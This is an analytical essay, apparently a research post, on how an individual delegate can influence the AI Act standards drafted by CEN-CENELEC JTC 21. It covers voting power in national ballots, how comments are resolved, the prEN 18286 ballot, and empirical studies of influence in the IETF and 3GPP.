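The Banzhaf measure, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, gives a simple estimate. Assume that each of the other countries tosses a coin, list every combination of votes that could result, and find the share in which the remaining country decides:

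Banzhaf measure = combinations of the others' votes in which this country decides / 2^(n − 1)

Here n is the number of countries. With 29 there are about 268 million combinations.

Germany has 83.5 million people. If enough countries are in favour, its vote decides whether the draft passes whenever the other countries voting no have between 76.1 and 159.7 million people in total. Luxembourg has 0.7 million people, so its equivalent range is only 0.7 million wide. Its vote can also decide the outcome through the count of countries, if exactly 15 others are in favour and their combined population is large enough.

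Treating each country's vote as a coin toss describes most ballots poorly, because a draft reaches the enquiry only after the working group has agreed on it. The calculation also works if each country is more likely to vote yes than no. The table uses CEN's 2026 population figures and the count of EEA members. It covers every combination of the five largest countries' votes and approximates the other 24 countries' votes with a normal distribution, so the figures are rounded.

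| Chance that each country votes yes | Chance that the draft passes | Germany pivotal | Netherlands pivotal | Luxembourg pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 21% | 6% | 3% |
| 70% | 64% | 53% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 98% | 15% | 2% | 0.05% |

In the coin-toss row, Germany is 7 times as likely as Luxembourg to be pivotal, although it has 123 times the population. This is mostly because a draft with random support often falls one country short of the 16 it needs, and each country counts equally towards that number. With 70 per cent support, the draft nearly always has its 16 countries, so the result depends on the population test. Germany's chance of being pivotal is then about 60 times Luxembourg's, rising to about 300 times at 90 per cent support.

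The expected level of support matters just as much in SC 42. If 40 countries vote independently and each has a 50 per cent chance of voting yes, a given country is pivotal in about 0.1 per cent of ballots, because approval seldom reaches 75 per cent. If each country has a 75 per cent chance of voting yes, the figure is 14 per cent.

### A large country or a small one

These figures must be multiplied by the chance that one delegate changes the mirror committee's vote. No one has measured that chance. If it is 2 per cent in Germany, where many companies take part, and 10 per cent in Luxembourg, then with coin-toss voting the German delegate would change the result of 0.4 per cent of ballots and the Luxembourg delegate 0.3 per cent. With 70 per cent support, the German delegate would change about 1 per cent and the Luxembourg delegate 0.09 per cent.

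A small committee cannot make up for that difference. Even someone who could dictate Luxembourg's vote would change only 0.9 per cent of ballots at 70 per cent support, slightly less than the German delegate with a 2 per cent chance of changing the German committee's vote. Luxembourg's committee also has 28 national delegates, so one newcomer would be a small part of it.

A country's weight depends on its population, not on how many experts take part. A delegate may therefore have the best chance of influencing a ballot in a fairly large country with few active experts. Poland has 36.6 million people and Romania 19.1 million, but neither publishes figures that show how many experts do the work. At 70 per cent support, a Dutch delegate with an 11 per cent chance of changing the Dutch committee's vote would be as likely to change the ballot as the German delegate. That 11 per cent is plausible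 if only a handful of people on the Dutch committee follow the draft closely.

Small countries have more influence in decisions inside JTC 21, where each country has one vote. If consensus fails, the committee can decide by a majority of its members whether to send a draft to a ballot. If 34 countries vote at random, with even odds, each country's vote decides the result 14 per cent of the time. A delegate who cares mainly about which drafts go forward therefore has less reason to prefer Germany to a smaller country.

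On the population test, a delegate who moves a country from yes to abstention has 35 per cent of the effect of one who moves it from yes to no. A German no vote cuts the population that other opponents need to represent from 159.7 million to 76.1 million, while a German abstention cuts it only to 130.4 million.

### Correlated votes and close ballots

Countries do not decide independently. They read the same draft, hear from the same companies and know something of one another's views, so a yes vote from one country is evidence that others will vote yes too.

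Suppose every level of support for a draft, from 0 to 100 per cent, is equally likely. In a ballot with one vote per country, each of n countries then has a 1/n chance of being pivotal, whatever the threshold. This is also its Shapley value. For a majority decision among 34 countries, assuming equally likely levels of support lowers the chance from 14 per cent to 3 per cent, because the votes tend to fall heavily on one side. For a 75 per cent threshold among 40 countries, the same assumption raises the chance from 0.1 per cent to 2.5 per cent, because high levels of support are no longer rare. Correlation between votes can therefore raise or lower the chance, depending on how close the expected support was to the threshold.

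Good information about a particular ballot is more useful than any general model. Suppose soundings suggest that the countries opposed to a draft, not counting the delegate's own, have between 140 and 180 million people, with every figure equally likely. If the number of countries in favour is high enough, Germany's vote decides the result 49 per cent of the time and Luxembourg's 1.7 per cent. If the range narrows to between 155 and 165 million, Germany's figure falls slightly to 47 per cent and Luxembourg's rises to 7 per cent. A delegate in a small country should therefore reserve national campaigns for ballots that look very close.

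Correlation between national votes also helps anyone whose written case against a weak clause can persuade the Dutch, Belgian and Danish committees as well as the one where it started, because their populations then count together. Companies with staff in several delegations already benefit from this. Safety-minded delegates can too, but they need to start early, because while a document is out for a vote, CEN-CENELEC's rules forbid discussing it formally in official meetings or circulating positions through official tools.

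### The ballot on prEN 18286

Agreement among experts can be a poor predictor of a ballot's result. Working Group 2 agreed unanimously on the text of prEN 18286, the quality management standard, on 14 October 2025, as ETUC reported the following month. The enquiry closed in January 2026, and the draft failed both of CEN's tests.

If all 29 EEA members voted and the draft failed both tests in the EEA count, at least 14 countries with a combined population of more than 159.7 million opposed it. A single country could have reversed that result only if the draft was exactly one country short and that country had enough people to close the population gap. Luxembourg is so small that this would have been very unlikely.

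No published account names the countries that voted no or gives their reasons. The national bodies had to give them, but the committee's papers are not public. According to the European Ombudsman, when a complainant asked about openness, the Commission replied that JTC 21's minutes could not be made public for data protection and copyright reasons.

The voting rules may help explain the gap between the experts and the countries. Experts in a working group serve in a personal capacity, and CEN-CENELEC advises them to keep national positions in mind because a draft can fail later. CEN also tells countries with technical comments to vote yes only if they could accept the draft without the changes they request. Under the temporary exception for AI, a positive result would have postponed all such changes to a later edition. So a country that broadly supported the standard but wanted one serious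 flaw fixed first had good reason to vote no. The 1,288 comments make it likely that some countries reasoned this way, though how many is unknown.

The timing of national publication may also have mattered. DIN published a German and English edition of the draft for public comment on 20 February and accepted comments until 20 April. German readers who waited for that edition were too late for the January ballot but could still try to influence the final one. A delegate on the responsible German committee had access to the draft much earlier.

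CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* confirms that the revised text passed the formal vote in June. It came out in July. Enough countries had changed their position within about 19 weeks for the text to pass, but nobody outside the committee can tell which revisions persuaded them without the national votes or the comments.

### Why the threat can matter more than the vote

A threat to vote no can change a draft's text even if the vote would not have changed the ballot's result, because the editor has to decide which comments to accept before knowing how the next ballot will go. Suppose ten countries each say they will vote no unless the editor repairs a particular clause, and each names a different one. If all ten voted no and the draft failed by a wide margin, no single vote would have changed the result, but an editor who fears that outcome may still repair all ten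 clauses.

The size of the threat depends on the cost of failure:

expected delay from one country's no = chance that its vote is pivotal × delay after a failed ballot

For prEN 18286, the delay between the enquiry and the end of the formal vote was about 19 weeks. With 70 per cent support for a draft like this, a German no vote adds about ten weeks of expected delay, and a Luxembourg no vote adds about one day. An editor under pressure to deliver would accept quite an inconvenient clause to avoid a no vote from Germany, but little more than a harmless rewording to avoid one from Luxembourg, unless other countries wanted the change too.

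CEN's guidance makes such threats more credible by linking votes to comments. Under this guidance, a country that rejected a draft at the enquiry should approve the final text unless the committee turned down its technical comments or the text has since changed too much for it to accept. The editor therefore knows roughly which changes would win that country's vote.

The same guidance makes bluffing difficult. If a country breaks the policy and its no vote causes a final draft to fail, the committee secretary contacts the national body about its position. If the country insists, the secretary reports it to the technical board. A delegate who threatens a no vote without the mirror committee's support is unlikely to convince anyone, since colleagues from the same country can contradict them. The delegate's useful work is therefore to persuade that committee, at home, to make a particular change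 the condition for a yes vote.

Rejecting a draft standard can also do harm, because the delay leaves companies without an agreed method for meeting the law. Legislators gave late standards as one reason for postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules. A safety-minded delegate will usually want the threat of a no vote to bring improvements to the draft, so that the country can vote yes.

The enquiry vote will soon matter more. In the first quarter of 2027, direct publication after a positive enquiry becomes the normal route for all European standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*. A committee can still make technical changes after a positive result, but it will then have to hold a four-week formal vote. That gives a committee in a hurry a reason to leave good suggestions for the next edition. A country that wants its change in the first edition will have to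 secure it before the enquiry or be ready to vote no in it.

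## How comments are resolved and where one person can change the text

A country that threatens to vote no has to say in written comments what would change its vote. Comments are also the main way delegates without a vote can alter a draft. Several people can rewrite or reject a comment before it reaches the final text, so a delegate needs to know who they are and when they decide.

### One comment from start to finish

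Anna, the delegate in the earlier example, wants providers to repeat their safety tests after a major update. In this invented case, the draft has one sentence on testing: "The provider shall test the AI system for safety before placing it on the market." Anna sits on the Dutch mirror committee and decides to comment during the enquiry.

She fills in a form with eight columns. CEN's *Use of the Commenting Form* explains the columns, and Austrian Standards' *Template for comments and secretariat observations* (2024) gives sample entries. Each comment takes one row, and Anna's would look like this:

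| Column | Anna's entry |
|---|---|
| Country | NL |
| Line number | 412 |
| Clause | 8.4 |
| Paragraph | 2 |
| Type (general, technical or editorial) | te |
| Comment | An update can introduce failures that tests on the earlier version could not find. |
| Proposed change | Add: "The provider shall repeat these tests before releasing an update that can affect safety, and shall record the results." |
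| Secretariat's observations | (blank until the committee decides) |

The form does not require Anna to propose wording. But if she leaves that column empty, the editor has to write the clause, and an editor with hundreds of other comments may find it easier to reject hers.

Anna's comment first goes to the Dutch standards body. According to CEN-CENELEC's *OSD CEN Voters training* (2026), a set of slides on the online drafting system, nobody outside the national body can see the comment at first. The person who casts the country's vote, or the leader of the national committee, can edit it, move it to another clause, share it as an official national comment or withhold it, in which case the European editor never sees it. They can also close commenting to committee members before the deadline, to leave time for this review. When the national body shares an imported comment, the body's acronym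 replaces the uploader's username.

People can also comment through organisations with partner or liaison status, without going through a national body. JTC 21 has 17 such organisations, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The trade unions used this route in June 2025, when an ETUC task force met to review two drafts and sent Working Group 2 a single set of comments (CEN-CENELEC, *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*).

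When the enquiry closes, CEN and CENELEC's central office combines all the comments in one table. CEN expects this by the next working day and expects the committee to meet about the comments within four months. In JTC 21, the editor circulates proposed answers before the meeting, and Anna can file a reconsideration request if she dislikes the answer to her comment. CEN's general guidance doesn't describe this step. Under that guidance, the committee decides on every comment at the meeting, which JTC 21 can do quickly if it discusses only the disputed answers.

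Under the rules, the committee should make it easy for commenters to attend the meeting, for example by holding it online. Afterwards, the committee's secretary records every decision in a table, with a reason for each rejection, and sends it to the full committee for final approval. Outsiders do not normally see the table.

The Bureau of Indian Standards has published some of its comment tables. In one from its mirror committee for SC 42, a commenter recommended adding a control specific to AI risk management. The reply, dated 11 June 2024, was that other parts of the standard already covered the point and no change was required. Anna should expect the same reply. She can prepare by naming the clause closest to hers and explaining what it misses.

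### Four outcomes for one clause

The working group can do at least four things with Anna's proposal:

| Decision | Text in the standard | What a provider that follows it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | "The provider shall repeat these tests before releasing an update that can affect safety, and shall record the results." | Run the tests and keep the results |
| Weaken | "The provider should repeat these tests after an update, where appropriate." | Nothing, although an auditor may ask why it did not |
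| Move to a note | "NOTE: Repeating tests after an update can help to identify new risks." | Nothing |
| Reject | No new text | Test once, before the first sale |

The group could also weaken the clause while keeping "shall". It could replace "an update that can affect safety" with "a substantial modification", which the AI Act defines to exclude changes the provider planned for in its original assessment. A provider that planned for its updates in that assessment might then never have to repeat the tests.

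Counting accepted comments therefore exaggerates a delegate's influence. Let the full clause be worth 1, the weakened version 0.3 and the note 0.05. If the chances of acceptance, weakening, a note and rejection are 20, 30, 20 and 30 per cent, Anna has a 70 per cent chance of seeing some trace of her comment in the standard. Its expected value is only 0.30:

0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.30

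These figures are illustrative, but a real delegate's record would need the same correction.

### What consensus gives a single objector

Anna can object if the group weakens her clause, and the consensus rule gives her objection some force. Consensus requires that no important interest sustains its opposition on a substantial issue. CEN's definition also requires the group to try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Unanimity is stricter, because it requires that nobody votes against.

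Under this definition, Anna has to maintain her objection after hearing the replies, and she has to speak for an important interest. Her objection also has to concern something substantial, such as a missing safety test rather than a preference for one synonym over another. The convenor, with the group's agreement, judges whether these conditions hold in the working group, and the chair judges this in the full committee.

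If Anna's objection qualifies, the convenor cannot settle it by majority. The group has to look for wording that both sides can accept. This takes up meeting time, so a group with a deadline may offer her a modest clause just to move on. One well-prepared person can gain a lot this way, especially on points that matter little to everyone else.

Anna's objection has less force in the full committee, where a majority of the national members can decide the matter if consensus fails. CEN-CENELEC's rules then require the committee to record any sustained opposition from national members or partner organisations. The rule does not mention individual experts, so Anna needs the Dutch delegation or a body such as ANEC to take up her objection. Otherwise the committee can send the draft to enquiry without recording that she disagreed.

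### When the group cannot agree

Koen Holtman, a member of JTC 21, has pointed out that a committee can always decide not to agree, and that this need not produce a weak standard. If experts cannot agree on any evidence-based way to show that a type of system is safe enough, the standard will not contain one, and providers of that type of system will have no way to comply. Holtman was replying to the worry that nobody knows how to verify the safety of very powerful AI. He thinks the most dangerous systems are the easiest cases, because experts soon agree that no method they could write down would show these systems to be safe.

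This argument depends on the requirement staying in the text. For example, a draft might require providers to show, by a method in Annex B, that their systems resist manipulation. If the experts could not agree on a method for AI agents, Annex B would not cover agents, and their providers could not comply with the standard. But the group might end the dispute by deleting the requirement, and providers of agents could then comply without testing for manipulation. Holtman acknowledges that the AI Act offers other legal routes to market, although he says they all involve some expert scrutiny.

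Anna risks losing the clause entirely if she refuses anything weaker than "shall" and a company's expert refuses anything stronger than "should", because the quickest solution is to leave it out. Accepting the weaker version is worth 0.3 to her, using the values above. If holding out leads to either the full clause or deletion, she should hold out only if the full clause has more than a 30 per cent chance.

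The wording of the law affects that chance. The Commission checks a draft before it goes to enquiry and may send it back if it leaves out something the Act requires, so companies that want a usable standard also have a reason to keep that material. The Commission has no such ground to object if a draft leaves out material that goes beyond the Act, so Anna should be readier to compromise there.

### The editor's advantage

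Meetings are too short for most disputes to reach an argument about consensus. The enquiry on prEN 18286 drew 1,288 comments and was due to close on 22 January 2026, and the five-day London meeting on reconsideration requests began on 2 March. The project editor had prepared answers to all the comments by the time ETUC published its February newsletter. Even if the editor had used every working day until the meeting, this would have required about 50 answers a day.

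If the group worked seven hours on each of the five days, it had 35 hours. Going through every comment would have meant 37 an hour, or one every 98 seconds. The table shows how many comments it could have discussed at a more realistic speed.

| Time for each comment | Comments discussed in 35 hours | Share of the 1,288 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 420 | 33% |
| 10 minutes | 210 | 16% |
| 20 minutes | 105 | 8% |

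Some comments would have needed no discussion because they corrected spelling or repeated other comments. But even if 40 per cent were like this, a group that spent ten minutes on each of the others could have discussed only 27 per cent of them, and the editor's answers would have settled the rest.

A simple model shows how much the editor's opinion is worth. Assume that experts file 300 reconsideration requests, that the group has time for 210 of them, and that it overturns the editor in 30 per cent of the cases it discusses. If the editor rejects Anna's comment and she files a request, her chance of success is:

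210/300 × 0.30 = 21%

If the editor accepts her comment, she loses only if somebody else files a request against it and wins. When all comments are equally likely to attract a request, her chance of success is:

1 − (300/1,288 × 210/300 × 0.30) = 95%

The number of requests and the share overturned are guesses, since no public record gives them. With fewer requests the group could hear them all, but Anna's chance after a rejection would still be only 30 per cent. The result also depends on the assumption that the editor's decision is independent of the comment's quality. In practice, editors reject many comments for good reasons, and persuasion would not have changed those decisions.

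The group working on the risk management draft was similarly short of time. The draft's 400 or more reconsideration requests would have filled nine and a half days of meetings at ten minutes each. ETUC reported in November 2025 that the group took them clause by clause, starting with the definitions and general requirements, and then the risk management process. If a group with a fixed deadline works in this order, requests about the last clauses and annexes are likely to get the least attention.

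Editors' power is limited because the working group can overrule them, and a country whose technical comment is rejected may vote against the final text. Still, Anna's best opportunity comes before the editor circulates the answers, when an hour of work will probably achieve more than a good speech in the meeting. She can ask which parts of her clause cause difficulty, offer wording that also satisfies another country's comment, and ask other national bodies to submit the same proposal.

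### How influence changes from scope to formal vote

The editor can accept Anna's clause only if it fits the scope, the opening statement of what a standard covers. For example, the scope of prEN 18283, the draft on bias, covers bias that the provider or the organisation using the system did not intend. A delegate could not add rules against deliberate discrimination by commenting on a later clause, because the group would reply that they were out of scope.

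A delegate can do less at each later stage:

| Stage | What one delegate can still change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal and scope | Which systems and harms the standard covers | National members decide, and at least five must commit to take part |
| Working draft | Definitions, structure and the first wording of each clause | Only members of the working group can take part |
| Comments inside the committee | Any clause within the scope | The editor's answers and the time for meetings |
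| Enquiry | Any clause within the scope | The national body's approval, and the chance that comments wait for the next edition |
| Comment resolution after the enquiry | How the group answers comments already made | Meeting time and the approval of the full committee |
| Formal vote | Obvious editorial errors | Technical comments wait for the next review |
| Review, within five years | Any clause | Companies have already organised their work around the text |

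At the formal vote, technical content can change only if the technical board approves limited changes, at the committee's request, to prevent the publication of a deficient standard. A delegate who finds a dangerous mistake at this point should therefore report it, but has little chance of getting a clause changed just to improve it.

During comment resolution, existing wording usually stays unless the group agrees to change it. If Anna had put her test clause into the working draft, its opponents would have had to persuade the group to remove it. A delegate can achieve more with the same arguments by writing the first version of a clause than by commenting on it a year later.

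Scope can still change late in drafting. The enquiry draft of prEN 18286 covered the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system. The final scope, listed by iTeh Standards, leaves out "improvement" and adds that the standard is mainly for organisations that put high-risk AI systems on the market or into service, and that it is not specific to any sector. Nobody outside the committee can tell who proposed these changes. The added sentence closely resembles the scope that Working Group 4 had already approved for its draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. If the group borrowed it, the proposer had the advantage of using wording that colleagues had already accepted.

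Such changes had ended by the time the formal vote opened on 14 May. The vote lasted four weeks, according to the project page of the Serbian standards body (ISS, 2026), although the rules then in force set eight weeks.

### The measures of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC's technical boards made early entry more important when they met on 14–16 October 2025. They wanted the AI Act standards to be available by the end of 2026 and adopted two exceptional measures:

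- JTC 21 was to form small drafting groups of experts who were already active, to finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments.
- After a positive enquiry, the committee could skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version.

The ordinary rules already allowed a committee to skip the formal vote, but only if it had accepted no technical changes after a positive enquiry. The October measure also allowed the committee to postpone considering technical changes.

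A newcomer who joined in November 2025 did not meet the "already active" condition, so they could not expect a place in a drafting group and would first see its text when it was almost finished. They could comment then, but comments at the enquiry might come too late for the first edition. Their best option was to find a member of the drafting group who would propose their wording.

New projects were also difficult to start. On 30 September, the technical board had postponed all proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request. A working group had to finish resolving the enquiry comments on its requested standards before it could begin anything else. A delegate who wanted to propose a separate standard on dangerous capabilities, for example, would have had to wait or take the idea to SC 42.

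The measures met opposition inside the committee. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025), a report from a regulatory news service, described them as a departure from the usual consensus-based process because selected experts would finish the drafts. Several of the key people involved had already spoken against them. ETUC also reported concerns among working group experts, without listing them. It said the committee's chair had prepared an implementation plan with the convenors and project leaders to take account of those concerns.

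CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that every draft would still go to its working group, and that the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. This answers part of the objection, since the working groups could still comment, but people who comment on a nearly finished text have less influence than those who write it, for the reasons given above. The boards had a reason to accept this loss of influence, since companies were waiting for standards that were already late.

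### A newcomer's definition in ten days

One newcomer's experience in 2026 suggests that the working groups remained open to new people. Eva Marečková, who advises small and medium-sized companies on using AI, joined Working Group 4 with a StandICT fellowship. Ten days after she got access to the group's documents, its minutes recorded a definition she had proposed, as part of resolving open conditions on a draft. Seven weeks later, the record of the draft's enquiry included seven formal comments she had written.

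Her method closely matches the procedure described above. Each comment began with an anonymised, documented case from a company and ended with replacement text. She and another Czech expert combined their comments in one table, which the Czech standards body submitted unchanged. A mentor from the fellowship programme helped her with the procedure. She says the group examined her definition on its merits and did not treat it as an interruption by a newcomer.

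This is useful evidence that a new delegate can get wording into a group's decisions very quickly. Marečková's ten days are counted only from when she got access, but six months before writing her account she had never seen a standards committee from the inside. Her experience suggests that the nine months another non-profit expert spent waiting for documents were a problem of access more than of learning.

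Marečková's story is weak evidence of how often fellows start this successfully. She chose to tell it, and her funder, StandICT, published it on a website that invites others to apply. If only 2 per cent of StandICT's 900 or more fellows had started as well, it would have at least 18 such stories to choose from. Fellows whose proposals failed have little reason to write about them.

Outsiders cannot easily check the details either. JTC 21's minutes are not public, and when Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission for another working group's minutes, the Commission answered that the department responsible did not receive them directly. Nothing suggests that the account is inaccurate, but an entry in the minutes does not establish that the definition remained in the final standard, and Marečková does not report what the working group did with her seven comments.

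The account also doesn't show what would have happened without her. The group was trying to resolve open conditions on its draft, so it may have needed a definition with or without her. Her counterfactual value on that point was close to zero if another expert would soon have proposed an equally good definition, but it could have been large if the group would otherwise have chosen a vague one that let companies avoid a requirement. Telling these cases apart would require the earlier draft, the competing proposals and the recollections of the other people in the meeting.

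Her aims also differed from those of a safety-minded delegate, because she wanted requirements that a company with ten employees could carry out. This can improve safety, since small firms are more likely to follow rules they can afford. But a proposal that reduces providers' costs will probably meet less resistance than one that adds a test, so a safety-minded newcomer should expect a lower success rate than hers.

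She writes that when the enquiry on logging closed in August 2026, the comments had come overwhelmingly from a few large member states. This bears on where a delegate should work, because a good comment from a smaller country may raise a point that nobody else in its national committee would have made, even though the country's vote carries little weight.

### When to join

How much a newcomer can change depends on the state of each draft. EN 18286 is finished, so a newcomer can change only its next edition. The logging draft has passed its enquiry, and under CEN's four-month guideline the committee should meet to discuss the comments by December 2026. Someone joining now can still support or oppose the answers to those comments. Drafts that have not yet reached enquiry offer the most room for new clauses. These may include the drafts on bias, datasets, cybersecurity and conformity assessment,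 though a newcomer would need to check their latest status.

A new delegate also needs time to get access and read the earlier discussions. If this takes three months and a draft goes to enquiry in two, the delegate will miss the drafting stage. They might do better to choose a later project, even on a slightly less important subject. Many of their colleagues will be learning too. According to slides the Council of the EU published in 2025, a large number of the experts joining JTC 21 were new to drafting standards.

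The general reforms beginning in the last quarter of 2026 will give national bodies four weeks to prepare before each enquiry, which should help volunteers who cannot read a long draft at short notice. From the first quarter of 2027, a working group will also be able to start writing while national members are still voting on whether to approve the project. A delegate who waits for the approval may therefore arrive after the first wording of a clause has been written.

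After a positive enquiry, the committee will have six weeks to choose the next step. CEN-CENELEC says the central office will publish the standard if the committee does not reply in that time. The committee must still consider every comment before publication. If it received as many comments as prEN 18286 did, it would have to consider 43 every working day for six weeks. Anna's test clause will have a much better chance if she persuades the group to include it before the enquiry begins.

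## What studies of standards bodies show about individual influence

The chances of success in Anna's example were guesses, because JTC 21 publishes almost nothing from which to estimate them. Researchers have had better access to other standards bodies, mainly those for the internet and mobile phones. Their results are mostly useful for estimating *a*, the chance that a group adopts a change once somebody proposes it, and much less useful for estimating *n*, the chance that nobody else would have proposed it.

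### An accidental experiment on names

The closest thing to an experiment comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary organisation whose engineers write the internet's protocols. Anyone can submit a proposal, called an Internet Draft, which expires after six months unless its authors revise it or the IETF publishes it. In the early 2000s about 80 new or revised drafts arrived each week, averaging 23 pages, so participants had to choose what to read.

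IETF staff announced each draft by email. When they were busy, usually just before a meeting, they sometimes typed "et al." instead of listing every author. In *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, Simcoe and Waguespack (2009) used this habit to test whether a well-known name helps a proposal. They counted an author as well known if that person had ever chaired an IETF working group. Their main sample was 3,719 drafts that individuals submitted between 2000 and 2003, each with two to five authors. In 127 of these, the email hid a well-known author's name.

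The simplest version of their model implies these publication rates:

| Authors of the draft | All names in the email | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No chair among them | 5.5% | about 0.5% |
| A chair among them | 15.5% | 3.9% (chair's name hidden) |

Drafts without a chair as an author also did 5 points worse when the email left out names, probably because they arrived in the rush before a meeting and got less attention. Simcoe and Waguespack therefore subtracted those 5 points from the 11.6-point drop for drafts with a chair, which left 6.6 points as the effect of the missing name. The total advantage of having a chair as a visible author was 10 points, so the name in the email accounted for about two-thirds of it. The published version of the paper, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, puts the share at up to three-quarters. The effect is large given that anyone who opened the draft could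 see all the authors on its front page.

The result depends on few documents. The IETF published five of the 127 drafts (3.9 per cent), whereas the model would predict about 13 if hiding a chair's name did no special harm. A second measure of reputation, the number of documents the hidden authors had already published, varied more across the sample and also gave a share of about two-thirds. When the model included both measures and full controls, the effect of hiding a chair disappeared but the effect of hiding a publication record remained, so readers may have cared more about past work than about the office.

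Names seem to have helped drafts by attracting attention. Participants discussed a draft on fewer mailing lists when the email hid a chair's name. Hiding a name made no difference for 1,326 drafts that came from working groups. The working groups had often commissioned these drafts, and people read them regardless of who wrote them. The IETF published 47 per cent of them.

A requested AI Act standard resembles a commissioned draft because the whole working group has to deal with it. A single comment on that standard is more like an individual submission because it competes with hundreds of others for the editor's time. The official form identifies a comment by country rather than by author, which should make a famous name less of an advantage in written comments, though not in meetings or private conversations. A newcomer could gain some of that advantage by asking an established expert to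 support their proposal openly.

Simcoe and Waguespack also tested whether the IETF was just lenient with its chairs. If so, the chairs' published documents should have been worse and drawn fewer citations. They drew more citations from other IETF documents and about as many from patents, while the results for academic journals were inconclusive. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively conclude that a known name was a fair guide to quality. A newcomer with an unusually good proposal can still lose out, because readers with little time judge it by the average newcomer's work.

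The experiment changed only the name on a proposal, so it measures the effect of the author's reputation. It cannot show what would have happened if the author had never written the proposal.

### Which companies get their way

In 1990, Martin Weiss and Marvin Sirbu published one of the first statistical studies of how committees choose between rival technologies. According to Leiponen's summary in *Clubs and Standards* (2005), a technology was more likely to win if large firms sponsored it and if its sponsors submitted many technical contributions. Market power among the buyers also mattered. Neither technical superiority nor the number of existing users made a significant difference.

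This is discouraging for a small non-profit with a better test method, although it can submit more written contributions. The finding on technical superiority should be treated with caution because quality is hard to measure, and a poor measure can hide a real effect. The link between contributions and success could also run the other way, because sponsors who expect to win have more reason to keep writing.

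Leiponen's own study covers 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile phone standards. More than 300 firms were members in 2000, but only 58 joined any of the coalitions that backed new work items. Changes to approved items were even more concentrated. In 2001 and 2002, 42 firms requested changes alone or with other firms, and Ericsson submitted 364 requests by itself. Many of the other members probably came to learn what the leading companies were planning. JTC 21 may be similar, if the national officer was right that at most five people write the standards. One active newcomer can therefore be a large addition to the drafting group.

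Firms that belonged to more outside industry groups also had more success inside 3GPP, even after Leiponen allowed for their size and patents. These groups let companies agree on a proposal before the official committee saw it. But Leiponen compared firms at roughly one point in time and warns that the data cannot establish cause. Firms may join more groups because they are already influential.

*Competing Through Cooperation* (Leiponen, 2008) later dealt with part of this problem by following firms over time. It used a merger of industry groups and the arrival of Asian firms as natural experiments, since both events changed which firms were connected. Belonging to industry groups led firms to contribute more to new 3GPP specifications, and the contacts they made there helped them change specifications already in progress. This is better evidence of cause, provided the merger did not also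 change what the firms wanted from the standards.

Both studies measure companies rather than individuals. An unknown number of engineers made Ericsson's 364 requests, and the count doesn't show what would have happened with one fewer engineer. A safety-minded delegate can conclude with more confidence that agreeing on text with others before a meeting, as the trade unions did, probably helps.

### What people in AI standards report

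Research on JTC 21 itself consists mainly of interviews. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Télécom Paris, combines interviews with the committee's experts and fieldwork. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams because their employers could afford it. Academics and civil society experts struggled to find time and money and were often frustrated. *A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman, 2024), an earlier paper from the same research, reports broad agreement that there are too few experts and that the procedures are hard to understand.

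A team can divide up a long draft and send someone to every meeting, but a delegate working alone has to skip some sections and meetings. The article *Generative AI and international standardization* adds that full-time standards experts are better at using the procedures, which makes it easier for them to advance their employer's agenda. The shortage of experts raises the estimated value of a lone newcomer, because it is more likely that nobody else will propose a given change. Inexperience lowers the estimate, because the group is less likely to adopt the change.

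Gornet also found that standards bodies avoid hard choices about values by keeping their texts general. As a result, the main JTC 21 standard on trustworthy AI risked mostly repeating existing legal and ethical requirements. A delegate could get many sentences into such a document and still add little, so a good study of influence would have to examine how specific the accepted text is.

Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, argue that companies with ample resources can shape technical standards to suit their commercial interests and weaken protection for the people affected (University of Birmingham, *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, 2025). They point out that the process lacks public scrutiny and that some groups have little chance to take part. This makes industry influence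 plausible, but they don't measure how much text it has changed. Yeung and Shaw want the Commission to take charge of the most politically contested standards by issuing common specifications. If it did, a seat on JTC 21 would lose much of its value for those subjects.

The Commission already has more influence than its formal role suggests. Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, studied how it steers three sets of standards bodies, using documents, conferences and ten research interviews. The Commission acknowledged that it had intervened in AI standards in exceptional ways and taken an active part in working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. Most of the people they spoke to would talk freely only off the record, so readers cannot trace some claims to a source.

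The European Commission wrote in January 2025 that organisations and experts on fundamental rights were taking part in AI standards work much more than in standards work for other product safety laws. This makes it harder to credit one delegate with a change. If a clause on discrimination becomes stronger, a consumer group, an equality body and a Commission official may all have asked for it, and each might sincerely give interviewers a different account of who made the difference.

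### Why the results transfer imperfectly

Most of the statistical evidence concerns compatibility standards, which let products from different companies work together. Phones have to connect to the network, for example, so firms gain from agreeing on almost any solution. Leiponen cites earlier research showing that many firms care more about finding a solution than about which one is chosen. But a provider may prefer that a safety standard contain no requirement at all. Opponents then have less to lose from a deadlock, so a proposal for a new test will probably succeed less often than a comparable proposal in 3GPP.

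People also argue harder when the stakes are higher. Simcoe (2006), in *Standard Setting Committees*, examined the worry that strategic manoeuvring was making consensus bodies too political to finish their standards on time. Simcoe and Waguespack report that Simcoe's later work found a much less contentious review for IETF documents that could not become formal standards. The AI Act drafts are at the other extreme because they can give companies a legal advantage, so acceptance rates from low-stakes documents are probably too optimistic for them.

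A second problem is that active participants choose to be active. A company whose product depends on a clause will send more people, write more comments and lobby harder outside the committee. If it wins, a simple comparison with less active companies overstates the effect of its comments by including the effect of everything else it did. Safety-minded delegates also choose where to take part, perhaps by joining groups where they expect to be welcome.

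Accepted proposals may also be ones that would have passed anyway. Working groups, rather than individual firms, submitted most of the change requests in 3GPP. Leiponen took this as a sign that the requests were correcting errors and omissions. Other engineers would probably have found many of these eventually.

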